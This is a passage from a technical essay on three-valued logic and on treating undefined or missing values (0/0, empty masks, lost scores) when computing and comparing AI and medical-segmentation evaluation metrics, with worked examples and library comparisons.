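| Supervaluation | U | U | T |
| Strong Kleene | U | U | U |

In both of Kleene's logics, no formula built from statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if" is true in every case. The Open Logic Project proves this by noting that if every statement is U, each connecting word returns U, so the whole formula is U. In two-valued logic, "q and (r or not r)" always has the same value as q. Kleene noticed that in strong Kleene logic, it is U when q is T and r is U. Adding a clause that excludes nothing can therefore turn a satisfied rule into an undetermined one.

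One drawback of supervaluation is that the value of a compound no longer depends only on the values of its parts. If p is U, then "p or p" is U, because it is T under one filling and F under the other, but "p or not p" is T. Both have the form "U or U", so "or" has no truth table. A program has to track which gaps are the same and, in the worst case, try every combination of fillings, of which there are 1,048,576 for 20 gaps. Supervaluation can also make an "or" sentence true when neither half is true, which some people find hard to accept.

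Most rules do not need supervaluation, because it can disagree with strong Kleene logic only if the same gap occurs more than once in a compound. In the coolant condition each test occurs once, and both methods give T at zero flow.

The result can also depend on whether we fill the gaps with truth values or numbers. Suppose a model attempted nothing, and consider "Its error rate was below 10% or it was at least 10%". If we assign each half a truth value independently, both could be F, so the sentence is U. If we assign the error rate a number instead, the sentence is T for every number. Yakhnis and Yakhnis (1996), in *Semantics and Correctness Proofs for Programs with Partial Functions*, find the second approach in a textbook by the computer scientist David Gries, whose example "x = 0 or y/x = 5" is true at x = 0 whatever number we choose for y/0.

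Filling gaps makes most sense for missing values. If a log is lost, one of the fillings describes what really happened. None of them does when an error rate is 0/0, and calling the sentence true then only reflects its form. Supervaluation may still be useful there, but it can't be justified on the grounds that one of the fillings must be correct.

### Results that arrive late

Test results often come in one at a time. Suppose a company will delay a release if a model fails a biology test or a cybersecurity test. The model has failed the biology test, and the cybersecurity result is pending. The delay condition is "T or U", which is T in strong Kleene logic, so the company can announce the delay at once. If the model had passed the biology test, the condition would be "F or U", which is U, and the company would have to wait for the cybersecurity result.

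The announcement is safe because strong Kleene logic is monotone, meaning that replacing a U with T or F never changes the value of a compound that is already T or F. The weak and middle logics are monotone too, and so is supervaluation. Blomet defines monotonicity using an information order in which U lies below both T and F. If each connective preserves this order, so does every formula built from them.

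Kleene had a practical reason to require monotonicity. An algorithm cannot generally tell a computation that will never finish from one that is slow. If it answers T while p is still being computed, that answer must be correct however p turns out. Kleene therefore allowed a table to give T for a U input only if it also gives T when that input is T and when it is F. The same rule applies to an output of F.

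Monotone tables that agree with two-valued logic on T and F can differ in only two entries for "and" and two for "or". Blomet counts 16 combinations, including the strong, middle and weak logics and a mirror image of middle Kleene logic that evaluates from right to left. The strong tables give T or F wherever any such table can.

As a result, we can rank the methods by how many cases they decide. Middle Kleene logic gives every verdict that weak Kleene logic gives, strong Kleene logic gives every verdict that middle Kleene logic gives, and supervaluation gives all of these and more. The methods can differ only when one gives a verdict and another gives U, so choosing a more cautious logic may make a company wait longer for a verdict but can't reverse it.

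The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz proposed a three-valued logic in 1920 that lacks this guarantee. He used the third value for what is possible but not settled, and he defined "if p then q" as true when both parts are U. The claim "If Model A passes, Model B passes" is therefore T while both results are pending. If Model A then passes and Model B fails, the claim becomes F, and an evaluator who published the earlier verdict would have to withdraw it.

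Entering F for pending results causes similar trouble. Before any results arrived, the company's delay condition would be "F or F", so its dashboard would show no delay, and the company would have to change the entry on Monday. Evaluators can also apply the safer approach to averages by calculating the lowest and highest mean that the pending scores allow.

Monotonicity applies when a U becomes T or F, but not when a T becomes F because someone regraded the test. It also assumes a fixed list of tests. Kleene treated "every" as a long "and", so "The model passed every test" becomes F at the first failure and T only when all the results are in. Adding another test could overturn the T but not the F. If the list is empty, Kleene's definition gives T, so a third value does not by itself flag a rule that never applied.

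### Passing only if T, or unless F

Someone eventually has to decide what to do when a condition is U. Yakhnis and Yakhnis describe a reactor with two sensors that measure neutron density. The reactor must shut down if either reading is above a critical value, but a sensor may fail to give a reading. The value is then missing, since the reactor has a neutron density whether or not the sensor works. Under the strong tables, one high reading makes the condition T even if the other reading is missing, but if the only available reading is low, the condition is U.

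| Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | "Either reading is too high" | Shut down only if T | Shut down unless F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | No reading | T | Yes | Yes |
| Normal | No reading | U | No | Yes |
| No reading | No reading | U | No | Yes |
| Normal | Normal | F | No | No |

The engineer has to choose between the last two columns by comparing the consequences of a needless shutdown with those of a missed emergency, because the logic doesn't determine which to use. If neither sensor gives a reading, "only if T" would keep running a reactor that nobody can monitor.

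Logicians make a similar choice when they define a valid argument. They call some truth values "designated", meaning good enough to count as holding, and an argument is valid if its conclusion has a designated value whenever all its premises do. If only T is designated, true premises always give a true conclusion, whereas if T and U are both designated, the guarantee is only that premises that are not false never give a false conclusion. *An Introduction to Kleene Logics, Class One* (Paoli, 2026) distinguishes four logics by this choice and the choice of truth tables.

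| Tables | Only T designated | T and U designated |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong Kleene logic (K3) | Logic of Paradox (LP) |
| Weak | Bochvar's logic (B3) | Paraconsistent weak Kleene logic (PWK) |

In a specification, designating only T means "passes only if T", and designating both T and U means "passes unless F". In each combination, some inference that people usually take for granted is invalid, so an evaluator who relies on it can make mistakes.

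In LP, a rule and its condition can both pass while the conclusion fails. Suppose the rule is "If the error rate was below 10%, the model is ready", but the model attempted nothing and is not ready. The condition is U, and the rule evaluates to "U or F", which is also U. Both pass under "unless F", so an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the model is ready.

The weak tables have more surprising effects. As Blomet shows, p can hold in Bochvar's logic when "p or q" does not, because q may be U. In PWK, "p and q" can hold when p is false, which is dangerous in a safety check. For example, suppose an agent must leak no passwords and must ask permission for at least 90% of its risky actions. If it leaks a password and takes no risky actions, the first requirement is F and the second is U. Under the weak tables the conjunction is U, so the agent passes if the rule is "passes unless F". Under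 the strong tables the conjunction is F, so the agent fails. Middle Kleene logic gives F if the password requirement comes first and U if it comes second. Anyone who uses "passes unless F" should therefore use the strong tables or check each requirement separately.

A logic can also set a higher standard for premises than for conclusions, counting an argument as valid if its conclusion is never F when its premises are all T. Blomet cites a theorem by Da Ré and colleagues that, under this definition, all 16 monotone sets of tables give exactly the valid arguments of ordinary two-valued logic. An evaluator can then reason in the usual way from established facts, as long as "not false" is enough for the conclusion.

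Bochvar's original language could express these choices directly. As Bonzio and Zamperlin explain, it had an operator that means "p is true" and always gives T or F. This operator can be used to define "p is not false".

| p | not p | p is true | p is not false |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | F | T | T |
| U | U | F | T |
| F | T | F | F |

The last two columns show the two pass rules. Both belong at the end of the calculation, because applying them earlier can reverse their effect. Suppose a model attempted nothing, and it passes only if the statement "The error rate was not 10% or more" is T. The statement is U, so the model does not pass. But if the software first turns "The error rate was 10% or more" from U into F, the word "not" turns that F into T, and the model passes. A program that stores 0/0 as NaN can do this by accident, because it treats "NaN is at least 10%" as false.

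The pass rules are not monotone either. When a pending result arrives, a model that passed under "passes unless F" may fail, and one that did not pass under "only if T" may pass. It is therefore worth storing the U as well as the pass or fail, so that readers can tell a provisional verdict from a final one.

### Which logic fits which gap

Missing values are the easiest case, because strong Kleene logic draws only conclusions that will still hold once the value is known. If the same missing value occurs several times in a rule, supervaluation can settle more cases, but it requires extra computation.

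Middle Kleene logic is the natural choice for describing software that evaluates conditions from left to right and may crash partway through. It correctly predicts that swapping two tests can break a working program. This sensitivity to order makes it a poor way to interpret a written requirement, unless the author meant the order to matter.

The weak tables suit statements that are defective rather than undetermined. Suppose a typing error makes a rule refer to an undefined metric. The strong tables would make "The test passed or [faulty clause]" true whenever the test passed, so the mistake might go unnoticed until the test failed. The weak tables return U every time, which would alert somebody to the mistake.

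Logicians disagree about whether the weak or strong tables suit undefined values such as 0/0. Ledda associates the weak tables with partially defined properties and the strong tables with unknown ones, which would put 0/0 under the weak tables. He also notes that the philosopher Timothy Smiley applied Bochvar's tables to presupposition failure. Kleene, however, introduced the strong tables with undefined values in mind. He used them to make sense of statements such as "If the function has a value here, then that value is the result of this calculation", whose second half is meaningless when the function has no value. Many useful rules have this form, including the rule about a model's error rate if it attempted any questions. Under the weak tables, such a rule is U when the value is undefined, which is the case its "if" clause was meant to handle.

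That seems a strong reason to prefer Kleene's strong tables for written rules, even when the undefined value comes from a division by zero. The main drawback is that a T for the whole rule can hide a U in one of its parts. A results table can avoid this by showing each part's value next to the verdict.

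## Ratios with zero denominators

A rule can stay at U until someone decides what to do about it, but a program that averages scores needs either a number for each part or an instruction to skip that part. The programmer usually makes this choice with a library option or a line of code, and it can change which model ranks first.

### Precision, recall and F1 from counts

A classifier is a system that sorts items into classes. Suppose one sorts customer messages into billing, delivery, refunds and threats. For each class, an evaluator counts the messages the model correctly put there (true positives, TP), those it wrongly put there (false positives, FP) and those that belong there but that it put elsewhere (false negatives, FN). Three common metrics use these counts:

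precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Precision is defined if the model predicted the class at least once, recall if at least one message belongs to the class, and F1 if either is true.

| Case | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The class occurs, but the model never predicts it | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0/0 | 0 | 0 |
| The class never occurs, but the model predicts it | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0/0 | 0 |
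| The class occurs and the model predicts it, always wrongly | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The class never occurs and the model never predicts it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0/0 |

Many textbooks and programs define F1 as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R). This agrees with the count-based definition on ordinary cases, but it is undefined in every row of this table. In the top two rows one of its inputs is missing, and in the third row P + R is zero. The count-based definition is undefined only in the last row, which is a good reason to prefer it.

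Recall is also easier to plan for than precision, which can be defined for one model and undefined for another depending on what each predicts. Whether recall is defined depends only on the test set, so the evaluator can check this once for all models before testing any of them.

### What the libraries return

The documentation for *precision_recall_fscore_support*, a function in the widely used Python library scikit-learn, lists the same three conditions. By default, the function returns 0 and issues a warning when a metric is undefined. The user can instead choose 0 without a warning, 1, or NaN. If the user chooses NaN, the function leaves the class with the undefined metric out of any average.

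The R package yardstick handles undefined values differently, as the expected warnings in its test file *tests/testthat/_snaps/class-f_meas.md* show. If there are two classes and precision or recall is undefined for the class of interest, yardstick returns NA, R's marker for a missing value. It also returns NA for F1, which is calculated from precision and recall. The warning includes the number of true cases the model failed to predict, or the number of predictions it made of a class that never occurred, so a user can tell which row of the table applies. With three or more classes, yardstick drops the undefined classes and averages the others instead of returning NA.

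The packages therefore treat some cases differently even when F1 is defined. If a class occurs in the data but the model never predicts it, scikit-learn counts its F1 as 0, while yardstick leaves the class out of the average. A model can get a higher average in yardstick by never predicting the class on which it performs worst.

### One undefined class in a macro average

A macro average is the unweighted mean of the class scores. Suppose the test set for the message classifier contains no threats. Model A never predicts a threat and has an F1 of 0.80 on each of the other three classes. Model B has an F1 of 0.84 on those classes but labels one harmless message as a threat. For the threat class, Model A's F1 is 0/0, which is undefined, while Model B's is 0.

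| Rule for 0/0 | Model A | Model B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter 0 | 0.60 | 0.63 | B |
| Enter 1 | 0.85 | 0.63 | A |
| Leave the class out | 0.80 | 0.63 | A |

All three rules have odd effects here. If the evaluator enters 0, a perfect model scores only 0.75, because every model scores 0 on a class with no examples. If the evaluator enters 1, a model that gets everything else wrong can still score 0.25. If the evaluator leaves the class out when its score is undefined, the class is dropped for Model A but still counts for Model B, whose single false alarm lowers its average from 0.84 to 0.63.

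A better rule is to choose the list of classes from the test set and use the same list for every model. Without the threat class, the scores are 0.80 and 0.84, so Model B scores higher. Its mistake still counts because it lowers recall for the class the harmless message belonged to. The evaluator can report the number of false threat alarms separately, which is more informative than an F1 of 0.

Unless the user supplies a list of classes, the scikit-learn function averages over every class that appears in either the correct labels or the model's predictions. It would average over three classes for Model A and four for Model B, giving 0.80 and 0.63. Model A would get 0.60 only if the user listed all four classes, because the function would then replace the fourth class's 0/0 with 0. The user can also fix the list at three classes.

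The effect on the average shrinks as the number of classes grows. If the metric is undefined for one of K classes, entering 1 instead of 0 raises the average by 1/K, which is 0.25 for four classes and 0.01 for a hundred.

By contrast, a class whose F1 is 0/0 doesn't affect a micro or weighted average. A micro average adds up the counts from all classes before dividing, and such a class adds nothing to the totals. A weighted average multiplies each class's F1 by the number of true examples in that class, which is zero here. But weighted F1 has a serious drawback. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that an additional error can sometimes raise it.

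Opitz also discusses averaging recall with a geometric mean, which heavily penalizes low recall on any one class. The value substituted for an undefined recall can then affect the score more than all the other recalls. If recall is 0.80 on three classes and undefined on a fourth, the geometric mean is 0.80 if the fourth class is excluded, 0.85 with a substitute of 1, and 0 with a substitute of 0, regardless of recall on the other three.

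### Two metrics called macro F1

Even evaluators who agree on how to treat 0/0 can get different results, because there are two formulas for macro F1. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, call them "averaged F1" and "F1 of averages". With n classes, where Pᵢ, Rᵢ and F1ᵢ are the scores for class i:

averaged F1 = (F1₁ + F1₂ + … + F1ₙ) / n

F1 of averages = 2P̄R̄ / (P̄ + R̄)

P̄ is the mean of the classes' precisions, and R̄ is the mean of their recalls. Opitz and Burst prove that the F1 of averages is never lower than the averaged F1, that the two are equal only if each class's precision equals its recall, and that the gap can get arbitrarily close to 0.5.

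In their example, a classifier gets 100 items right in each of two classes and makes 10,000 errors, all in the same direction. One class then has perfect recall and very low precision, and the other has the reverse. Mean precision and mean recall are both 0.505, so the F1 of averages is also 0.505, while the averaged F1 is 0.02. If the errors are split equally between the two directions, both formulas give 0.02, although the classifier gets just as many items right. The choice of formula can also reverse a ranking. In another example, making a classifier favor one class raises its F1 of averages from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers its averaged F1 from 0.49 to 0.48.

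Where an undefined value enters the calculation depends on the formula. Suppose the message test now contains 75 threats and 100 messages in each of the other three classes, and the model never predicts a threat. It predicts each of the other classes 125 times and is correct 80 times, so each has a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.71. For threats, recall and F1 are 0 and precision is 0/0.

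| Rule for the undefined precision | Averaged F1 | F1 of averages |
|---|---|---|
| Enter 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Enter 1 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Leave it out of the mean precision | 0.53 | 0.62 |

The averaged F1 needs no rule here because the F1 for threats, calculated from counts, is 0. It needs one only if a class is absent from both the test set and the predictions. The F1 of averages needs a rule whenever any class has an undefined precision or recall, and the choice of rule changes the score by up to 13 points in this example.

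yardstick would remove the threat class and report 0.71, higher than any score in the table, for a model that missed all 75 threats. If the model began to predict threats and identified five of them correctly, with no false alarms, its score would fall to about 0.57.

Opitz and Burst set undefined precision, recall and F1 to 0. They recommend the averaged F1 over the F1 of averages, because the F1 of averages gives higher scores when errors are lopsided. The averaged F1 also has the advantage of needing substitute values less often.

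Readers often can't tell which formula an evaluator used. Opitz examined 42 papers describing classification contests in SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, and found that only 23.8% gave a formula for their metric. One team reported that it had trained and tuned its model without knowing that the organizers calculated macro F1 from averaged precision and recall. A formula alone does not specify the value to use at 0/0, so a paper needs to state that too.

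### Scans with nothing to find

In medical image segmentation, a system marks the pixels that belong to a structure such as a tumor. Evaluators compare the marked area, called a mask, with a reference mask drawn by an expert. If a scan shows no tumor, the reference mask is empty.

The most common measure of overlap is the Dice score, which is twice the number of pixels the two masks share, divided by the sum of their pixel counts. This is F1 computed on pixels instead of boxes, so it is 0 if exactly one mask is empty and 0/0 if both are.

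Suppose a test has ten scans, five with tumors and five without. Two systems each average 0.80 on the scans with tumors. On the healthy scans, one system marks nothing and the other marks a stray pixel on each.

| Rule when both masks are empty | Careful system | Careless system |
|---|---|---|
| Enter 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Enter 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Leave the scan out | 0.80 | 0.40 |

If doctors want a blank result on a healthy scan, entering 0 is clearly wrong because it makes the two systems look the same. Both of the other rules distinguish the systems, but they give the careless system a 0 on a healthy scan for marking a single pixel. If a stray pixel is harmless in practice, Dice is a poor metric for healthy scans under any convention, and it would be better to report how often each system raises a false alarm large enough to matter.

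*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) presents a framework in which users describe their problem before choosing a metric, including whether the system could return a result with no target structure. A large international group of experts developed it through repeated rounds of consultation. The reasoning is that a metric stands in for what doctors or biologists care about, so its suitability depends on the task. Starting with the task seems better than starting with a universal substitute value, since a blank mask may be a success in cancer screening but a malfunction in a program that outlines the heart.

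Distance measures raise a different problem. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any point on either boundary to the nearest point on the other. A variant called HD95 uses the 95th percentile of these distances instead of the largest, so that a few stray points do not determine the result. Lower values are better for both.

The Hausdorff distance is undefined if either mask is empty. If only one is empty, the points on the other have no nearest point, and infinity is the natural value because removing points from a boundary never shortens the distance to the nearest remaining one. If both are empty, there are no distances to compare, and 0 is the natural value because no point is out of place. Dice is 0/0 when both masks are empty, and it has no such natural value.

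Software does not follow these arguments consistently. Podobnik and Vrtovec (2024), in *Understanding implementation pitfalls of distance-based metrics for image segmentation*, gave empty masks to 11 open-source tools, in the versions available in July 2025:

| Tool | Dice, both empty | Hausdorff, one empty | Hausdorff, both empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anima | Empty text | Empty text or NaN | Empty text |
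| EvaluateSegmentation | Error | Error | Error |
| Google DeepMind | NaN | ∞ | ∞ |
| MedPy | 1 | Error | Error |
| Metrics Reloaded | 1 | NaN | 0 |
| MISeval | 1 | A random positive number | 0 |
| MONAI | 1 | NaN | NaN |
| Plastimatch | 0 | A very large integer | Error |
| pymia | 1 | ∞ | ∞ |
| seg-metrics | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SimpleITK | ∞ | Error | Error |

The worst entry is the 0 that seg-metrics returns when one mask is empty, because it gives a system that misses a tumor completely the best possible distance. MISeval's random number is nearly as bad because it looks like an ordinary measurement. An error message is inconvenient, but it forces the evaluator to decide what to do.

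Reporting NaN is safe only if the evaluator notices it. Suppose a system misses the tumor in half of the scans and draws the boundary within 2 mm in the rest. If the averaging program skips NaN, the mean distance is at most 2 mm because it leaves out the system's worst failures.

These tools also disagree about non-empty masks, because they extract boundaries differently and use different formulas. In *MeshMetrics*, Podobnik and Vrtovec (2025) report differences of more than 100 mm for the same pair of non-empty masks. Such differences make it more important for a paper to name the tool and version it used, which Podobnik and Vrtovec say authors frequently fail to do.

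A single infinite value makes an average infinite, so some evaluators use a large finite penalty instead. In *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise*, Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues (2026) compare methods for training a shared model across hospitals whose expert labels contain mistakes. For Dice, they leave out a class that is absent from both masks. For HD95, they enter 0 if both masks are empty and 1000 if only one is. A correct blank mask therefore improves a system's average HD95 but doesn't affect its average Dice score.

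The penalty of 1000 can dominate the mean. On LIDC, a set of chest scans, the standard training method had a mean HD95 of 280 even with clean labels. The median image has 64 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) on each side, at a spacing of 1 mm, so no two points in it are more than about 111 mm apart. If the other images are of similar size, a mean of 280 is possible only because of the penalty, and we can estimate that between 19% and 28% of the cases had exactly one empty mask. The mean then mostly measures how often a system missed the target entirely or marked a target that was not there. Replacing 1000 with the longest possible distance in the image would bring the mean below 111, even with the same masks.

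Bujotzek and colleagues sensibly used the penalty to stop systems from gaining by returning empty masks. A clearer way to do this is to report both the share of cases with exactly one empty mask and the mean distance in cases where neither mask is empty.

### Adding a small constant

Programmers often prevent division by zero by adding a small number, usually written ε, to the denominator. The program no longer crashes, but the constant acts as a hidden substitute value. Consider three versions of the Dice score for two empty masks:

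- Without a constant, the score is 0/0.
- With ε in the denominator only, it is 0/ε, which is 0.
- With ε in the numerator and the denominator, it is ε/ε, which is 1.

The size of the constant can matter too. With ε added to both the numerator and the denominator, a single stray pixel on a healthy scan gives a score of ε/(1 + ε), which is practically 0 if ε is a millionth but 0.5 if ε is 1.

A constant can also make a correct answer impossible to accept. LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, includes a task called SARA in which a model calculates how much tax someone owes. The scorer is meant to accept answers within about 10% of the reference. If p is the model's answer and r the reference, it accepts the answer when

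|p/(r + 0.1) − 1| < 0.1

The 0.1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when no tax is due. But if r is 0, the correct answer p = 0 gives |0 − 1| = 1, far above the limit. Only amounts between 9 and 11 cents would pass, and the scorer reads answers as whole numbers, so no answer can pass. According to *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, this affects 4 of the 96 test cases. A program that copied every reference answer would score 92 out of 96.

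The scorer would also reject the exact answer for any nonzero tax bill of 90 cents or less. When p equals r, the left side of the condition is 0.1/(r + 0.1), which is below 0.1 only if r is more than 0.90. For large bills the constant makes no practical difference, which probably helps explain why nobody noticed the problem in ordinary use.

The same scorer had a much more damaging fault. It deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* rescored the saved answers of three models after fixing each fault in turn:

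| Model | Original scorer | Decimal points kept | Exact zero also accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 8 | 87 | 91 |
| GPT6 Luna | 9 | 83 | 87 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 | 84 | 88 |

Because of the constant, each model lost credit for the same four of the 96 answers. This lowered every score by about 4 percentage points but did not change the models' ranking. Fixing only the decimal points would have made the scorer accept an answer of 10 cents when the correct answer was zero, while still rejecting an answer of zero.

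The repaired scorer treats zero references as a separate case and requires an answer of exactly zero. Another option is to remove the division, as with the reactor's coolant condition. The test |p − r| ≤ 0.1 × r accepts answers within 10% of any positive reference, and accepts only 0 when the reference is 0. It must use "≤" because "<" would again reject the correct answer when the reference is 0.

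### When the denominator is close to zero

A denominator does not have to be exactly zero to cause trouble. Some AI safety experiments train a strong model on answers from a weaker one, to learn how much of the strong model's ability survives poor supervision. Researchers summarize the result as the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the weak model's score, "ceiling" is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and "weak-to-strong" is the strong model's score after training on the weak model's answers. A PGR of 0% means that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% means that it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers.

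Suppose the weak model scores 60 and the strong model trained on its answers scores 62. The PGR then depends heavily on the ceiling:

| Ceiling | Gap | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 10% |
| 62 | 2 | 100% |
| 61 | 1 | 200% |
| 60.5 | 0.5 | 400% |
| 60 | 0 | Undefined (2/0) |
| 59.5 | −0.5 | −400% |

The strong model gained two points over its supervisor in every row, but lowering the ceiling by one point, from 60.5 to 59.5, changes the PGR from 400% to −400%. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points from sampling alone. Asking both models the same questions can reduce the error in the gap between their scores, but a gap of one point may still be mostly noise.

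A rule that handles only an exact zero misses very small denominators, which can produce extreme values that distort an average. Suppose nine tasks each have a gap of 20 points, of which the strong model recovers 4, and a tenth has a gap of 0.5 points and a gain of 2. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is 20% on each of the first nine tasks and 400% on the tenth, so the mean is 58%. Dividing the total gain by the total gap gives 38/180.5, or 21%, which describes the results much better.

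Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by publishing all three scores and the plain gain in points, which is always defined. If they also want a percentage, they should set a minimum gap before the experiment and not calculate PGR below it. Choosing the minimum afterwards would let them drop inconvenient tasks.

### Control groups with no successes

An uplift study tests whether an AI system helps people do a task, such as a difficult laboratory procedure. One group uses the system and a control group does not. A common summary is the risk ratio, the success rate with the system divided by the success rate without it. If no one in the control group succeeds, the denominator is zero. This is most likely when the task is hard and the groups are small.

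Suppose 4 of 20 people succeed with the system and none of 20 succeed without it. The risk ratio is 20%/0%, which has a direction (more success with the system) but no size, like the cost per solved task of an agent that solves nothing. If the true success rate without the system were 14%, a group of 20 would have no successes in about one study out of 20, and if it were 0.02%, the group would almost always have none. With a true success rate of 20% in the assisted group, the ratio would be 1.4 in the first case and 1,000 in the second, and the study can't rule out either.

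Statisticians sometimes add a constant to the numbers of successes and failures in both groups. The estimate then depends mainly on the constant:

| Added to each count | Calculation | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4.5/0.5 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 4.1/0.1 | 41 |

(The groups are the same size, so their totals cancel.)

Each constant corresponds to a Bayesian prior, which describes how plausible each success rate was before the study and is updated with the results. Adding 1 to each count gives the average estimate for someone who initially considered every success rate equally plausible. Adding 0.5 or 0.1 corresponds to a prior that puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. A researcher who adds a constant is therefore making an assumption about the control group and should state it.

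Under the prior that treats all rates as equally plausible, the estimated success rates are 23% with the system and 5% without it, and the probability that the system helps is about 98%. But the average of the plausible risk ratios is infinite, because control rates very close to zero produce enormous ratios. Even in a Bayesian analysis, the researcher would therefore have to report the ratio's median or a range instead of its average.

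The difference between the success rates is easier to use. It is defined whenever both groups contain at least one person, and it is 20 percentage points in the raw data and about 18 in the Bayesian estimate. But it can make changes in rare outcomes look trivial. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is a tenth of a percentage point, yet it doubles the success rate, which may matter a great deal if success means making something dangerous. Publishing the number of successes and the size of each group lets readers calculate either the difference or the ratio.

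If nobody succeeds in either group, the risk ratio is 0/0. If the groups are equal in size, adding the same constant to every count makes the ratio exactly 1, which looks like a finding that the system gives no help. The ratio is 1 however large the groups are, but with 20 people in each, either success rate could plausibly be as high as 13%, while with 2,000 in each, the limit would be about 0.15%.

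## Combining item scores when some are undefined or missing

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A gets 70 right and 20 wrong, and has no score on the other 10. Model B gets 76 right and 24 wrong. Assume for now that Model A's ten scores are missing rather than undefined, because it answered the questions but the grading software lost the results. Which model did better depends on how the tester combines the item scores.

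| Rule for the ten unscored items | Model A | Model B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as zero | 70.0% | 76.0% | B |
| Exclude | 77.8% | 76.0% | A |
| Compare the 90 shared items, if B got 5 of the other 10 right | 77.8% | 78.9% | B |
| Compare the 90 shared items, if B got 8 of the other 10 right | 77.8% | 75.6% | A |
| Fill in A's own average | 77.8% | 76.0% | A |
| Report bounds | 70% to 80% | 76.0% | Undetermined |
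| Declare A's total undefined | None | 76.0% | No comparison |

### Counting as zero

A tester who counts an unscored item as zero treats it as a failure by the model. This is reasonable if the model caused the gap, for example by returning nothing or writing an answer that no program could read. It also gives every model the same denominator. The rule rewards models that always return something, since even a guess might earn credit. Counting the item as zero is unfair when the tester caused the gap, as in this example, where Model A could lose up to ten points because of a bug in the grader.

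Zero is also not always the worst score. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the government subsidizes. It reports a confident-error rate, the share of questions a model gets wrong without saying that it does not know. A tester who entered 0 for a failed reply on that metric would give the model the best possible score.

Counting unanswered items as wrong can distort a comparison between two conditions if they are more common in one of them. In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models questions from Japanese medical licensing exams, first with their images and then without. GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell by 23.1 points without the images. But models in the GPT-5 family sometimes declined to answer because the figure was missing, and these replies counted as wrong. Part of the measured benefit of images for these models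 therefore comes from their noticing that a picture was missing. Such replies were rare, and Xun and colleagues ran a separate test in which the models had to guess.

When an overall score is an unweighted average over categories, a zero in a small category can lower it much more than a zero in a large one. The overall score in *JMed48k* is the unweighted mean of 11 professions. The dentistry exams supply 771 questions with images and the public health nursing exams only 36. One failed reply therefore lowers the overall score on such questions by about 0.25 points in public health nursing and about 0.01 points in dentistry.

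### Excluding

Excluding the ten items amounts to assuming that Model A would have done as well on them as on the other 90, because exclusion always gives the same score as filling each gap with the model's own average. Filling the ten gaps at 77.8% adds 7.78 points to Model A's 70, and 77.78 out of 100 is again 77.8%.

Averaging only the items that have scores is safe if the gaps are random. If a model tends to crash on hard items, this method inflates its score by leaving those items out. For example, suppose a model gets 90% of 50 easy questions right and 50% of 50 hard ones, for a total of 70%. If it crashes on a random half of the hard questions, its score rises to 76.7%. If it crashes on all of them, its score rises to 90%.

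Exclusion also means the two models are scored on different sets of questions. Model A's 77.8% comes from 90 questions and Model B's 76% from 100. If the ten extra questions were unusually hard, they lowered only Model B's score.

### Comparing only the items that every model has

The tester can fix this by dropping the same ten items for Model B. If Model B got k of them right, it has 76 − k right answers on the remaining 90, against Model A's 70. Model A leads if k is at least 7, the models tie if k is 6, and Model B leads if k is 5 or less.

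Scoring only the shared items removes differences in difficulty, but it also discards a model's correct answers on items where the other model has no score. If Model B got all ten of the dropped items right, its score on the shared items is 66/90, or 73.3%, and Model A leads. That result would be strange if Model A had no scores on those items because it could not do them. The rule therefore works best when scores are missing for reasons unrelated to the models' abilities.

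Using only the items that have scores for every model also discards more data as the number of models grows. If each of 28 models is missing a random 2% of the items, only about 57% of the items have scores for all 28. Adding a new model can shrink this shared set and change the published scores of earlier models.

In *WebCoderBench*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026) scored 12 language models on 1,572 requests for web applications, but scored two agents on only 165 of them, because people had to enter the agents' requests by hand. One table ranks all 14 together. Liu and colleagues describe the 165 requests as a random subset, so there is no reason to expect them to be easier, but an average over 165 requests has about three times the sampling error of an average over 1,572. They observe that MiniMax Agent scored lower than the model it is built on, MiniMax-M2. Comparing the two on the same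 165 requests would have been fairer and would not have required any new runs.

### Estimating the missing scores

Imputation means filling a gap with an estimate. A tester who thinks the model's own average is too crude can use other models' results on the same items. If the tester gives Model A the same result as Model B on each of the ten items, Model A has 70 + k right answers and leads if k is at least 7. This is the same condition as before, because adding the same ten results to both models cannot change which one is ahead. A more elaborate method would estimate each item's difficulty and each model's ability.

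All of these methods assume that the existing scores predict the missing ones. A model that does well on the other items gets credit for the missing items, even if it would have failed them. The methods are most useful when few scores are missing and the tester knows why. Readers still need to know how many scores are estimates, because the total doesn't show this.

*WebCoderBench* computes its overall score as a weighted sum of z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a result lies above or below the mean. A result equal to the mean has a z-score of 0, so a tester who leaves out a metric without rescaling the other weights accidentally imputes an exactly average result. A z-score can also be undefined. If every application gets the same result on a metric, the standard deviation is zero and each z-score is 0/0.

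### Reporting bounds

A tester who does not want to guess can calculate the lowest and highest totals that the missing scores allow. If item scores run from 0 to 1, the scored items add up to r, and m of the n items are missing, then

lowest mean = r / n

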